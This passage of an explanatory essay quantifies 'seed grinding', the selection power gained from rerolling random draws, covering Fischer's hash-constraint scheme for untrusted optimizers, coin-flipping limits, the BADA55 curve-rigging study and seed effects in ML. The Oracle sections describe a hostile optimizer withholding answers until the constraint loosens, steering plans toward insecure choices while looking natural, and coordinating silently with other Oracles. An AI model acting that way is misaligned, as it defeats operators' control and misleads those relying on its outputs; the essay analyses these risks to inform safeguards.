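they can cancel up to ln(n)/β units of penalty. With β = 1, a penalty of 6 makes an action about 400 times less likely than one without a penalty. One hundred tries can cancel 4.6 of those 6 units, which leaves the action only about four times less likely than the other was in an honest draw. If one seed fixes the draws at every step, the grinder can also compare whole courses of action and keep the one it likes best.

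### Fischer's random constraint

These methods assume that a trusted program can find acceptable options and then pick one at random. In his post *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer, a co-author of the work on aspirations, considers a case where the only system that can find them is an "Oracle", a powerful optimizer that people can question but whose goals they do not trust. The Oracle returns outputs that score well on the stated objective, but it may choose among them for a purpose of its own.

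Fischer thinks a simpler method would do if the only worry were a badly stated objective. One could give all acceptable outputs the same score, add random noise to each score and have an optimizer return the output with the highest total. The noise makes the choice random, so grinding its seed is again equivalent to grinding the seed of a uniform pick. But an Oracle with its own goals might not return the output with the highest total, so he proposes restricting what it may return.

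Let S be the set of acceptable outputs and D the set of dangerous outputs within S, with sizes |S| and |D|. The operators draw a random hash function, which assigns each possible output a value from 0 to m − 1. They then ask for an acceptable output whose value is 0. Anyone can check the answer by testing whether it is acceptable and whether its hash value is 0. Fischer calls the technique "proof-of-optimization", after the proof-of-work puzzles that some blockchains use.

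Any given output has a 1/m chance of getting the value 0 and so surviving the constraint. On average, |S|/m acceptable outputs survive. The probability that at least one dangerous output survives is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(some dangerous output survives) ≤ |D|/m.

The operators also need some acceptable output to survive, and a correct average doesn't guarantee that. Fischer uses a "strongly universal" family of hash functions, in which any two different outputs are equally likely to get any pair of values. Whether one output survives then says nothing about whether another does, so the variances add up, and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, gives

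P(no acceptable output survives) < m/|S|.

The operators should therefore choose m much larger than |D| and smaller than |S|. Suppose that there are 10^15 acceptable outputs, a million of them dangerous, and that m = 10^12. About 1,000 acceptable outputs survive, and the probability that none does is below 1 in 1,000. The probability that any dangerous output survives is at most one in a million. Without the constraint, an Oracle could return a dangerous output every time.

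A uniform draw from all 10^15 acceptable outputs would be dangerous once in a billion times. Under the scheme, the Oracle instead chooses among about 1,000 random survivors, which multiplies the risk by up to 1,000. It has as much choice as a grinder with about 1,000 tries, or 10 bits. Raising m reduces this choice, and Fischer notes that when m is close to |S|, roughly one acceptable output survives, so the scheme approximates a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. But often none survives, which happens about 37 percent of the time when m equals |S| and the hash is fully random.

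The argument depends on D being much smaller than S. Fischer believes it is because he thinks an output is dangerous only if something has selected it for a purpose other than the stated one, and highly selected outputs are rare. A commenter objected that many plans are dangerous without such selection. For example, a plan for curing cancer might leave the default password on a database, and outsiders could then copy the Oracle. Fischer accepted that his technique does not prevent such omissions, but he thought they were easier to guard against than a hostile superintelligence. Another commenter doubted that D is small for tasks ambitious enough to change the course of the world, because the technology involved could usually also be used to take over the world.

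Both objections limit the scheme to modest tasks, as Fischer does. If a tenth of the acceptable outputs are dangerous, no value of m is both much larger than |D| and smaller than |S|. Grinding would then matter less, because even an honest draw would be dangerous one time in ten. Grinding does the most damage when dangerous outputs are extremely rare, which is also when the scheme otherwise works best.

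### Drawing the hash again

The number that selects the hash function is the seed of this scheme. If someone draws n hash functions and chooses which one the Oracle must satisfy, a dangerous output has n chances to survive. Adding these up gives

P(a dangerous output survives at least one of the n hashes) ≤ n × |D|/m.

In the example, 100,000 redraws raise the limit from one in a million to one in ten. After a million redraws the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out, even though m is still 10^12 and every answer still passes both checks.

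Even if the dangerous output survives, the Oracle still has to return it. An Oracle with the same aim as the grinder would do so, but one that picked at random among about 1,000 survivors would return it only about one time in 1,000. A grinder working alone therefore gains much less than the limit allows.

The grinder also needs to know which hashes let a dangerous output through. A grinder with a list of all million dangerous outputs has to hash each of them on every try, and one try in a million succeeds. A grinder who knows only one dangerous output computes one hash per try, but only one try in 10^12 succeeds. In both cases, the first success takes about 10^12 hash computations, or roughly 17 minutes at a billion per second.

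With some hash functions, no search is necessary. Fischer notes that the scheme does not require cryptographic hashes, and his proof is correct for a hash drawn honestly. But one standard strongly universal family multiplies the digits of an output by random coefficients, adds the products and another random number b, and takes the remainder after division by a prime m. Anyone who may set b can make a chosen output survive in one step. For example, if m = 7, the output's digits are 3 and 5, and the coefficients are 2 and 4, then the products add up to 26, and setting b = 2 gives 28, which leaves the remainder 0.

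The limit of n times the honest probability does not apply here, because it assumes that each seed alone is an honest draw. Only the length of the seed limits someone who can calculate the right seed. A cryptographic hash would force the seed chooser back to trial and error, but trial and error is still feasible with m = 10^12.

### An optimizer that withholds answers

Fischer himself warns that if an Oracle gives no answer, the operators may conclude that the constraint was too hard and try again with a smaller m. He writes that this could be very dangerous if the Oracle had an answer and withheld it until m was small enough for a dangerous output to survive.

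Lowering m raises the limit just as redrawing the hash does. At m = 10^7, a dangerous output survives with a probability of up to one in ten, the same limit as for 100,000 redraws at m = 10^12. If the operators lower m by a factor of ten at a time, the limits for all the attempts from 10^12 down to 10^7 add up to about 11 percent. At m = 10^6, the limit reaches 100 percent. An Oracle that stays silent whenever the surviving outputs don't suit its goals can also get the operators to redraw the hash at the same m, so that they unintentionally do the grinding for it.

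One commenter proposed starting with a huge m and slowly lowering it until a mathematical proof appeared, so that the Oracle would have very few proofs to choose from. Fischer replied that this is dangerous for the same reason. The commenter had assumed an Oracle that doesn't withhold answers, and said that people should give up on one that does.

Recognizing such an Oracle is difficult because the operators must know roughly how large S is. In the example, the probability that no acceptable option survives is below 1 in 1,000, so silence would be strong evidence that the Oracle was unable or unwilling to answer. But if the operators' estimate of |S| is too high by a factor of 10,000, usually no acceptable option will survive, and an honest Oracle will have nothing to return. Fischer calls choosing m the key challenge and suggests estimating |S| from similar problems, such as easier ones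 with known solutions.

Fischer's remedy is to ask several Oracles the same question, or to modify an Oracle according to its performance, and compare the results. An Oracle that claimed to have no answer would risk exposure if another found one. He concedes that this fails if all Oracles above some level of ability adopt the same strategy. They might do this without communicating if each could work out which questions the others would also refuse to answer.

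## What a given number of bits can buy

The limit of log2(n) bits applies to probabilities, but the effect of grinding also depends on how much better or worse the grinder's favorite is than the other options. If 1,000 approved plans differ only in the color of a report's cover, a grinder who gets the plan they want has used about 10 bits with no real effect. If one of the plans would release a dangerous virus, the same 10 bits could cause a disaster.

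### Bell curves, heavy tails and rare events

Many scores roughly follow a bell curve, with most options close to the average and very few far from it. The best of 1,000 independent draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average score. If plans average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a grinder with 1,000 tries gets, on average, a plan that scores about 82 points.

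A short argument gives a limit for any number of tries. Let M be the highest of n draws, measured from the mean, and let E[ ] stand for the average. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t × M)] ≤ n × exp(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward, so taking the average first can only lower the result. The second replaces the largest of n terms with the sum of all n, each of which averages exp(t²σ²/2) on a bell curve. Taking logarithms and setting t to √(2 ln n)/σ, the value that makes the limit tightest, gives

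E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

For 1,000 tries the limit is 3.7σ, slightly above the true figure, and it holds even if the draws depend on one another. The limit is about 1.18σ times the square root of the number of bits, so doubling it takes four times as many bits. A grinder would need a trillion tries to raise the limit to 7.4σ.

Some quantities, such as losses from disasters, have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. In a simple model, the probability that an option's value exceeds x is (s/x)^α, where s is the smallest possible value and a lower α makes extremes more common. This probability equals 1/n when x is s × n^(1/α), so the best of n tries grows like n^(1/α). With α = 2, quadrupling the number of tries doubles the best result, no matter how many tries the grinder has already made. On a bell curve, by contrast, each doubling of the tries adds less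 than the one before.

A grinder may also care only about whether some event happens, such as the harmful plan being selected in the running example. If the event has probability p on each try, the chance that it happens at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the first success takes 1/p tries on average. With one thousand tries, a 1-in-100 event is practically certain, but a one-in-a-million event has only about a 0.1 percent chance of happening.

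| Tries | Bits | Bell curve: average best, in standard deviations above the mean | Heavy tail with α = 2: median best, as a multiple of s | Chance of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 38 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 1,200 | 63% |

Going from 1,000 tries to a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations to the bell-curve result, but it multiplies the heavy-tailed result by about 32. The rare event stays unlikely for most of the table, but even a small chance can matter a great deal if the loss is large. If the event would cost a trillion dollars, 1,000 tries raise the expected loss from $1 million to $1 billion.

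### Can one bit make a plan unsafe?

Commenters on Fischer's post, *How to safely use an optimizer*, disagreed about how much harm a single bit can do. The one who had warned of a default database password in a plan to cure cancer also imagined a hostile Oracle whose operators let it choose only between two databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. Both are respectable options, but the commenter thought that choosing MongoDB, with its history of insecure default settings, would almost guarantee that outsiders eventually copied the Oracle. In this scenario, the Oracle picks MongoDB every time and truthfully praises its flexibility, and the operators see nothing wrong.

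Another commenter replied that this choice corresponds to far more than one bit. Under Fischer's random constraint, one bit means that two acceptable outputs survive and the Oracle may return either of them, or nothing. It can't change the database in the plan it chooses. Another participant agreed and said that measuring optimization in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears".

Under the definition of bits used for seed grinding, the effect of a given number of bits depends on how common the decisive feature is among honest plans. Suppose half of them use MongoDB. The power to set the database raises the probability of MongoDB from 50 to 100 percent, a factor of two, or one bit. Choosing between two random plans raises it only to 75 percent, the chance that at least one of them uses MongoDB. The difference is much larger for a rare feature. If one honest plan in 1,000 has a fatal flaw,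 choosing between two random plans raises the probability of the flaw only to about 0.2 percent, while the power to insert it at will raises it to 100 percent, a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

The first commenter is therefore right that one bit can remove every chance of a safe outcome, but only if an honest draw would already be unsafe at least half the time. In that case, the operators' main problem is the approved set. The reply is right that a single decision can be worth many bits, although "far more than one" is an overstatement if the two databases are equally common. Where harmful plans are as rare as Fischer's scheme requires, one bit can raise a risk of one in a million to at most two in a million.

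A plan also has many features, and a seed fixes all of them together. Suppose a plan has 20 yes-or-no details, and an honest draw sets each one like a coin toss. On average, the grinder will like 10 of the details in a random plan and about 11 in the better of two plans. Getting all 20 takes about a million tries. Someone who can edit the plan directly can set all 20 at once, which is equivalent to 20 bits of grinding.

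In the example, the operators also ask for dozens of plans, and every plan uses MongoDB. If half of honest plans used it, 24 honest plans would all use it in about one in 17 million batches, so an Oracle that makes this happen exerts 24 bits over the whole batch. Only one of those bits affects the plan that the operators carry out, and the other 23 make the choice look natural.

### Scans of random seeds

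*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) measures how much the seed alone can change a machine learning result. Picard trained the same small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, for 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent.

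On a bell curve, the best of 10,000 draws should be 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which here gives a predicted best of 90.91 percent. The actual best was about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Picard also trained 500 networks for longer, which gave a mean of 90.70 percent and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. The predicted best of these was 91.31 percent, and the actual best was 91.41 percent. The two errors go in opposite directions and are small enough to be chance, so the bell curve describes these results well.

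Ten thousand tries amount to 13.3 bits, which raised accuracy by only 0.8 points over an average seed. Someone who uses the classifier would hardly notice, but the same bits may be very valuable to an author. Picard points out that computer-vision researchers widely consider a gap like the 1.82 points between the best and worst seeds significant, even an argument for publication.

Seeds had a larger effect in the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a test of 1,024 seeds. For each seed, the researchers generated images from 10,000 written prompts and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The best, or "golden", seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking largely held on another 10,000 prompts. Some seeds tended to produce gray images or borders regardless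 of the prompt.

The generator starts each picture from random noise. In this test, a given seed supplied the same starting noise for every prompt, so the choice of seed affected all 10,000 pictures in the same way. If a program instead draws new noise for each picture, lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancel out. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) used new noise for every picture. They trained 25 image generators that differed only in their training seeds, then evaluated each with 10 sampling seeds. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Changing the training seed moved the score 3.2 times as much as changing the sampling seed, because a training seed has a lasting effect on the network.

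That lasting effect can be worth a lot of money. A network with a lucky training seed reached the same FID with up to half the compute of an unlucky one. But the advantage depended partly on the conditions. When the researchers tuned a setting called guidance separately for each combination of seeds, 8 of the 25 training seeds moved five or more places in the ranking.

### Searching for better language models with random seeds

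In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) take a pretrained language model and add a small amount of random noise to its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A seed sets the noise. They make 5,000 versions this way, test each on 200 training questions, and keep the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and the method returns the most common answer. They call the method RandOpt and describe its search step as essentially best-of-n sampling applied to weights.

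With the same amount of training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-Instruct solved 64.8 percent of the puzzles without further training and 85.0 percent with RandOpt. Two common forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, reached 69.0 and 68.5 percent. On a chemistry test, however, GRPO scored 51.0 percent and RandOpt 43.0 percent.

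The comparison is uneven because RandOpt answers each question 50 times and the reinforcement-learning models answer it once. Voting among several answers helps even without any search for good seeds. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, quote RandOpt's results for the best single version of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. These results separate part of the effect of selection from the effect of voting.

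| Mathematics test | Original model | Best single version | Vote among the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 43.2% | 48.5% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 58.8% | 67.9% | 76.4% |

Picking one version out of 5,000 accounts for about a third of the total gain on MATH-500 and half of it on GSM8K, and voting accounts for the rest.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, attribute even less to selection in stronger models. They reproduced the large gains, then took a vote among 50 random answers from the unmodified OLMo model, which solved 92.1 percent of the Countdown puzzles. Searching 5,000 noisy versions of the model and taking a vote among the best 50 solved 91.7 percent. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were often too unreliable for a vote. With Qwen2.5-1.5B,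 voting alone solved at most 34.3 percent of the Countdown puzzles, and the search raised this to 37.4 percent.

The two teams disagree sharply about how well voting works without selection. Gan and Isola report a score of only 66.8 percent for it on the same OLMo model and puzzle, which would mean that most of the improvement comes from selection. A further test by Dufour and colleagues supports the lower estimate of selection's effect. In that test, the best single version of OLMo beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones.

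Luck on a short test could explain most of that drop. If a model answers about two-thirds of 200 questions correctly, chance gives its score a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The best of a few thousand equally good versions would then score 11 or 12 points above average. The effect of chance is probably smaller, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right.

Dufour and colleagues also prove that selection can help only if the random choice persists from the test questions to the new ones. If the program draws new noise for each question, a version's score on the old questions contains no information about its next answer, so picking the highest scorer is no better than picking at random. A person who grinds the seed of a plan does not face this problem, because people will get the same plan that the grinder looked at.

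Keeping many versions also resembles quantilization. If the score is continuous, the distribution of the retained versions approaches the top fraction of the original distribution as the number of versions grows. Keeping 50 of 5,000 therefore approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and each retained version reflects about 6.6 bits of selection. The single best version reflects 12.3 bits, but according to the 2026 results it is worth much less than a vote among 50 less strictly selected ones.

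### Searches that build on earlier tries

A search can achieve more if each round starts from the winners of the last. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a method that selects the best noisy versions of a model, trains one model to imitate their reasoning, and adds new noise to that model. After four rounds, a single OLMo model scored 92.9 percent on GSM8K, while a competing method with the same compute scored just under 89 percent. These are the developers' own figures, and the training step may explain part of the gain.

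Bits from separate rounds add up, so four rounds of 1,000 tries each allow up to 40 bits, while 4,000 tries in one round allow only 12. Extra rounds don't help a grinder who draws from a fixed list of plans in this way, because a second search starts again from the same list.

Cendra and colleagues instead improved the search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next version to test. On Countdown with a very small model, 200 guided tries reached an average score of 17.1 percent on the selection questions, compared with 13.2 percent for 1,000 random tries. The log2(n) limit does not apply to such a search, because the later tries are no longer plain random draws.

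Guidance works when searching over weights because similar changes to them tend to have similar effects. But with a good pseudorandom generator, neighboring seeds lead to unrelated plans, so a seed grinder can't use earlier results to choose which seed to try next.

### When the score is flawed

Some grinders have no private agenda and simply want a plan with a higher official score. Goodhart's law applies to them too. Suppose that the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both of which follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_V and σ_E. The share of the gain that is real is then

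σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²).

If the two spreads are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The grinder overestimates the winning plan, but more tries still produce a better plan on average.

The result can be much worse if a flaw in the score gives a few bad options high scores. Suppose that 999 options in 1,000 have true values on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score measures these correctly. The other 1 in 1,000 gets the highest score but has a true value of −20. As the number of tries increases from 20 to 1,000, the winner's average score rises, but its average true value falls from 1.4 with 20 tries to 0.4 with 100 and −11.5 with 1,000. The last figure is so low because, with 1,000 tries, an option with a true value of −20 wins 63 percent of the time.

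Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a similar rise and fall in experiments with language models. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and used the imitations to pick the best of n answers. The large model's rating of the chosen answers followed the curve

d × (A − B × d),

where A and B are positive constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and then falls. Since d grows slowly, from about 2.4 at 1,000 tries to 3.6 at a million, a grinder can make many tries before passing the peak.

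Experiments by Cendra and colleagues show that a short test can cause a milder version of this. On MATH-500 with the smallest model, their guided search raised the average score on the selection questions from 37.0 to 44.6 percent, while accuracy on new questions fell from 30.7 to 28.6 percent. In one GSM8K run with a larger model, they ranked all 200 candidates by selection score. Accuracy on new questions rose with that score through the lower three-quarters of the ranking. Near the top, the selection score rose from about 80 to 88 percent, but accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68 percent.

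These results are preliminary, and the search sometimes found runs that also did better on new questions. The best Countdown run with a 3-billion-parameter model scored 10 points higher than the next-best run during selection and was 13 points more accurate on new questions. The failures reflect chance in a small set of questions more than a fault in the scoring rule. When the researchers enlarged the set from 200 to 1,000 questions on GSM8K, their best run's accuracy rose from 71.0 to 73.5 percent.

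More questions don't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 points of a 3-billion-parameter model's gain on GSM8K came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Only 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. The score was still useful, but it measured both formatting and mathematical ability.

Dufour and colleagues compared RandOpt with a variant that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds fixed random noise to the scores the model assigns to words. In a chemistry test, the model had to sort reactions into ten classes, some much more common than others. The variant was more accurate overall, at 42.7 percent against 39.4, because it chose the most common class more often. Its average accuracy across the ten classes was lower, at 26.7 percent against 29.7.

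## What counts as a try

The limit of log2(n) bits is useful only to someone who knows n, and records of a selection seldom include it. A log may show one run with one seed even though the operator had already checked a thousand seeds on a laptop. Estimating n requires deciding which events count as tries.

An event counts as a try if someone could see or predict a result and still discard it, whatever the operator calls it and whether or not the seed changed. Checking seeds on a laptop therefore counts, even if the selection program never runs. Partial knowledge of the result is enough, so an official who learns only that the selected plan is expensive and asks for another has made a try.

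A draw doesn't count as a try if nobody could foresee its result, even if someone discards it. Suppose a server loses power before the program has selected anything, and nobody could have computed the result in advance. The replacement draw has the same probabilities as the lost one, even after a million such failures.

Parallel copies count as separate tries if someone chooses among their results. Suppose an organization runs 50 copies of an AI agent, each with its own seed, and each copy selects one of the 1,000 plans in the running example. If a manager reads the 50 results and carries out one of them, the manager has had 50 tries. If the organization carries out all 50, every result is a fair draw because none was discarded. The chance that at least one is harmful rises from 0.1 to 4.9 percent, but only because the organization made 50 selections.

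Whether resubmitting to a verifier counts as another try depends on whether the verifier can make mistakes. If it never does, a program that draws candidates honestly and takes the first one to pass still picks uniformly from the approved set, so the rejected candidates are not tries. Real verifiers can err. Suppose a verifier runs a random sample of tests on each submission, and a flawed candidate passes 5 percent of the time. Someone who submits that candidate up to 14 times has a 51 percent chance of getting it approved. Each submission is a try because the submitter sees the verdict and can discard it by submitting again. This is a reason to cap submissions by AI agents.

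### Reruns and vetoes

Operators sometimes rerun a selection because of a technical fault. The rerun is harmless if the fault is real and has nothing to do with the result. But if the operator can look at the plan before reporting a fault, the report works as a veto.

Suppose an official may reject the first result but must accept the second. Let p be the probability that a draw produces something the official doesn't want. The official ends up with it only if the first draw produces it and the second draw produces it again, which has probability

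p × p = p².

One veto cuts the probability of an unwanted event from 50 percent to 25 percent, or from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the original probability is p, k vetoes reduce it to p^(k+1).

A single veto gives two tries, so it can make an outcome at most twice as likely, which is one bit of selection. But it can make an outcome less likely by a much larger factor. Suppose a tenth of the approved plans include an outside audit, and the official dislikes audits. The veto cuts the chance of an audited plan by a factor of ten, from 10 percent to 1 percent. The chance of an unaudited plan rises only from 90 to 99 percent, or 0.14 bits. Bits of selection measure how far someone can raise a probability, so they are a poor guide to how far someone can lower the chance of a rare safeguard.

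A veto can't make any plan more likely if it cancels the selection and nobody draws again. But people who still need a plan will usually draw again, and so might the operators of an optimizer that withholds answers.

Even a real fault can distort the draw, without anyone intending it, if the fault depends on the result. If a program crashes whenever it selects a plan from the longer half, and the operator reruns it with new seeds until it works, each of the shorter plans becomes twice as likely to be selected. Rerunning with the same seed avoids the problem if the same seed gives the same result.

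### Cleve's theorem on coin flips

People may also produce a seed together, so that no single person controls it. If one of them learns the result first, that person can pretend the connection failed. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties who exchange messages cannot completely remove this advantage.

In Cleve's setting, the two parties send each other messages for r rounds, and each then outputs a bit, 0 or 1. When both are honest, their bits agree with a probability of at least ½ + ε. The bias of a bit is the distance between its probability of being 0 and one half. Cleve's theorem states that at least one party has a way of cheating that gives the other's bit a bias of at least

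ε/(4r + 1).

If honest parties always agree, then ε = ½ and the minimum bias is 1/(8r + 2). This is 10 percentage points for one round, 1.2 points for 10 rounds and 0.12 points for 100.

The proof uses a cheater who follows the rules until it quits. At every stage, each party can compute a default bit, which it would output if the other went silent then. Before any messages, the two default bits are independent, so they agree more than half the time only if they are already biased. By the end they agree with probability at least ½ + ε, so agreement has to increase as the parties exchange messages.

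A cheater who wants a 0 computes its own default bit at some round. If the bit is 0, the cheater sends one more message, which tends to make the other party's default 0 as well, and then quits. If the bit is 1, the cheater quits at once. Either party may cheat and may want either value, so Cleve defines four such strategies for each round, plus one strategy of quitting at the start. The biases of these 4r + 1 strategies average at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one strategy has a bias that large. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the cheater never has to break a code.

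The theorem assumes that the honest party must still output a bit after the other party quits. It also assumes that no trusted outsider supplies the randomness, and that a party has time to compute its default bit before its next message is due. A calculation too slow to finish before that deadline would break the last assumption.

With more than two parties, the result depends on how many may cheat. In *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, Beimel, Omri and Orlov restate Cleve's bound as a bias of order 1/r when at least half of the parties can be malicious. Cleve notes that if fewer than half are malicious, known protocols make the bias negligible, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

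Cleve also describes a two-party protocol that limits the damage. Before each round, Bob has sent Alice an encrypted secret bit. Alice then sends Bob a bit, and Bob reveals the key to his. The round's result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, so Bob knows it as soon as Alice's bit arrives. If he dislikes the result and withholds the key, Alice substitutes a random bit. In a one-round protocol, he therefore gets the unwanted result 25 percent of the time, the same as with a veto.

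With more rounds, the parties take the majority of the results. Bob's refusal matters only if the other results are almost evenly split, and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds. In a protocol of 101 rounds, the other 100 results tie only about 8 percent of the time. According to Beimel and colleagues, for more than two decades the best protocols known had a bias of t/√r, where t is the number of corrupted parties.

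Quitting can therefore be worth much less than a veto, but only if the remaining party finishes the flip alone. A committee that restarts whenever a member drops out gives that member a new try each time.

### Changing the procedure instead of the seed

In the running example, a seed that gave the fraction 0.41726 led to plan 418 because the program rounded up. Rounding down would have selected plan 417, and counting from the bottom of the list would have selected plan 583. A different generator, or a new version of the same one, would probably have led to an unrelated plan.

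Each of these procedures gives a fair draw if someone fixes it before anyone knows the seed. If someone who knows the seed compares the procedures, each one counts as a try. The choices multiply, so four ways of ordering the list, three generators, five software versions and two rounding rules give up to 120 tries, or 6.9 bits, with a single seed.

One example comes from elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. Its users rely on a few standard curves, which are equations whose coefficients a standards body has fixed. A body that secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could search for such a curve and make it the standard. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, written as mock advice to the saboteur, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) estimated how hard that would be. In place of a real weakness, they used a harmless marker, the string BADA55 in a coefficient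 written in base 16. The work is often called the BADA55 study.

The researchers began with curves that come with a published seed. Anyone can hash the seed to check that it produces the curve's coefficient, but this doesn't show how many seeds the standards body tried. They looked for coefficients beginning with BADA55EC, which about one seed in 4.3 billion produces, and also required the curves to pass the public security tests. They found one within seven hours on 41 graphics processors.

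Brainpool, a German standards group, had tried to prevent this by taking its seeds from the digits of the constant e. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the rest of the procedure still left a lot of freedom. They combined the following choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Natural constant, such as π, e or cos(1), or its reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits | slightly over 2 |
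| Rounding or cutting off the last digit | about 1.5 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter | 9 |
| Length of the input | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| How to derive the inputs for the two coefficients | 8 |

No single choice here looks suspicious. A designer could defend one hash function as widely trusted and another as the newest standard. Together, the choices give about a million (2^20) procedures, which the team enumerated in a few hours on a computer cluster. The first stage covered about 8.6 billion candidate curves, of which more than 262,000 passed the security tests.

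A 128-digit coefficient has about a 1 in 136,000 chance of containing the marker, so a million procedures should produce it about eight times. The team presented one of the successful procedures, which starts from cos(1), as a simpler and more natural version of Brainpool's. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) applies the usual formula for independent tries to a pool of 2^20 curves, which gives a 65 percent chance that at least one has a one-in-a-million weakness.

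Even a rule to take the smallest coefficient that passes the tests leaves other choices open. Bernstein and colleagues list nine remaining decisions, including the security level, the size of the underlying prime number and the shape of the curve. These allow 294,912 combinations, or about 18 bits.

The totals depend on the team's judgment of what the public would accept. The study doesn't claim that anyone rigged an actual standard, but it gives reasons to doubt that outsiders would notice. In the team's experience, people shown a single procedure could think of only a few ways to vary it and found it inconceivable that a million alternatives existed. A published procedure limits the number of tries only if someone reruns it. The team discovered that Brainpool's published procedure did not produce most of Brainpool's own curves, and found no sign that anyone had pointed this out.

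### Language models that vary with the same seed

A rerun is a weak check if the same seed can give different results, as it often does with language models. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

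Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. This can slightly change the results, which can lead the model to pick a different word, and the texts diverge from there. At temperature zero, the model always takes its top-scoring word, so the seed should not matter. The lab sent the same request to a Qwen model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers.

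A person who can resend a request therefore gets extra tries while the published seed stays the same. Someone who runs the server has more control. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators with fixed prompts and seeds. Repeating a run exactly always gave the same image, bit for bit. With most models, however, generating the image in a batch instead of alone changed it nearly every time, and using a different type of graphics processor could also change it. Most of the changed images were equally valid. An operator could thus generate images in several batches or on several processors, keep the favorite, and later reproduce it for an inspector in the same setting.

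Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the rewritten kernels, up from 26.

Two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this method, but the loss of speed has slowed adoption. The paper *LLM-42* (January 2026) reports that a single request that needed a reproducible answer could slow a whole batch by 56 percent, and that developers used such modes largely for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (August 2026) proposes keeping most of the faster kernels and controlling how the server schedules requests.

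The reproducible modes also fail in some cases. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the random generator always give exactly the same scores for possible next words. In September 2026 they reported tests of vLLM and SGLang that varied the batch, the division of long prompts into chunks and the reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four reproducible configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every kind of test, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 comparisons when the chunks changed. These failures are possible extra tries, but some may not be usable because a different score doesn't always lead to a different word.

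Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's reproducible mode when generating text, but slower than the ordinary modes. Its guarantee covers a fixed model, number format and platform. An operator who can change any of these after learning the seed has more tries, even with a deterministic system.

### Effective n

Tries that nearly duplicate one another give the grinder less than the same number of independent ones. One can correct for this with an effective n, the number of independent honest draws that would give the grinder the same chance of seeing a wanted outcome. If the outcome has probability p in one draw and probability P of appearing at least once in all the tries, then

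effective n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p).

Suppose each try after the first copies an earlier result with probability s and is otherwise a fresh draw. Then n tries contain 1 + (n − 1)(1 − s) fresh draws on average, which is close to the effective n for a rare outcome. If 90 percent of later tries are copies, 100 tries count as about 11, or 3.4 bits instead of 6.6. The BADA55 study's factor of 1.5 for rounding has a similar explanation, since rounding and truncating give the same digits about half the time.

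Repeated results don't prove that the tries were copies. If one option has a probability of 99.9 percent, independent draws will produce it almost every time, but each draw still has the full 0.1 percent chance of producing something else.

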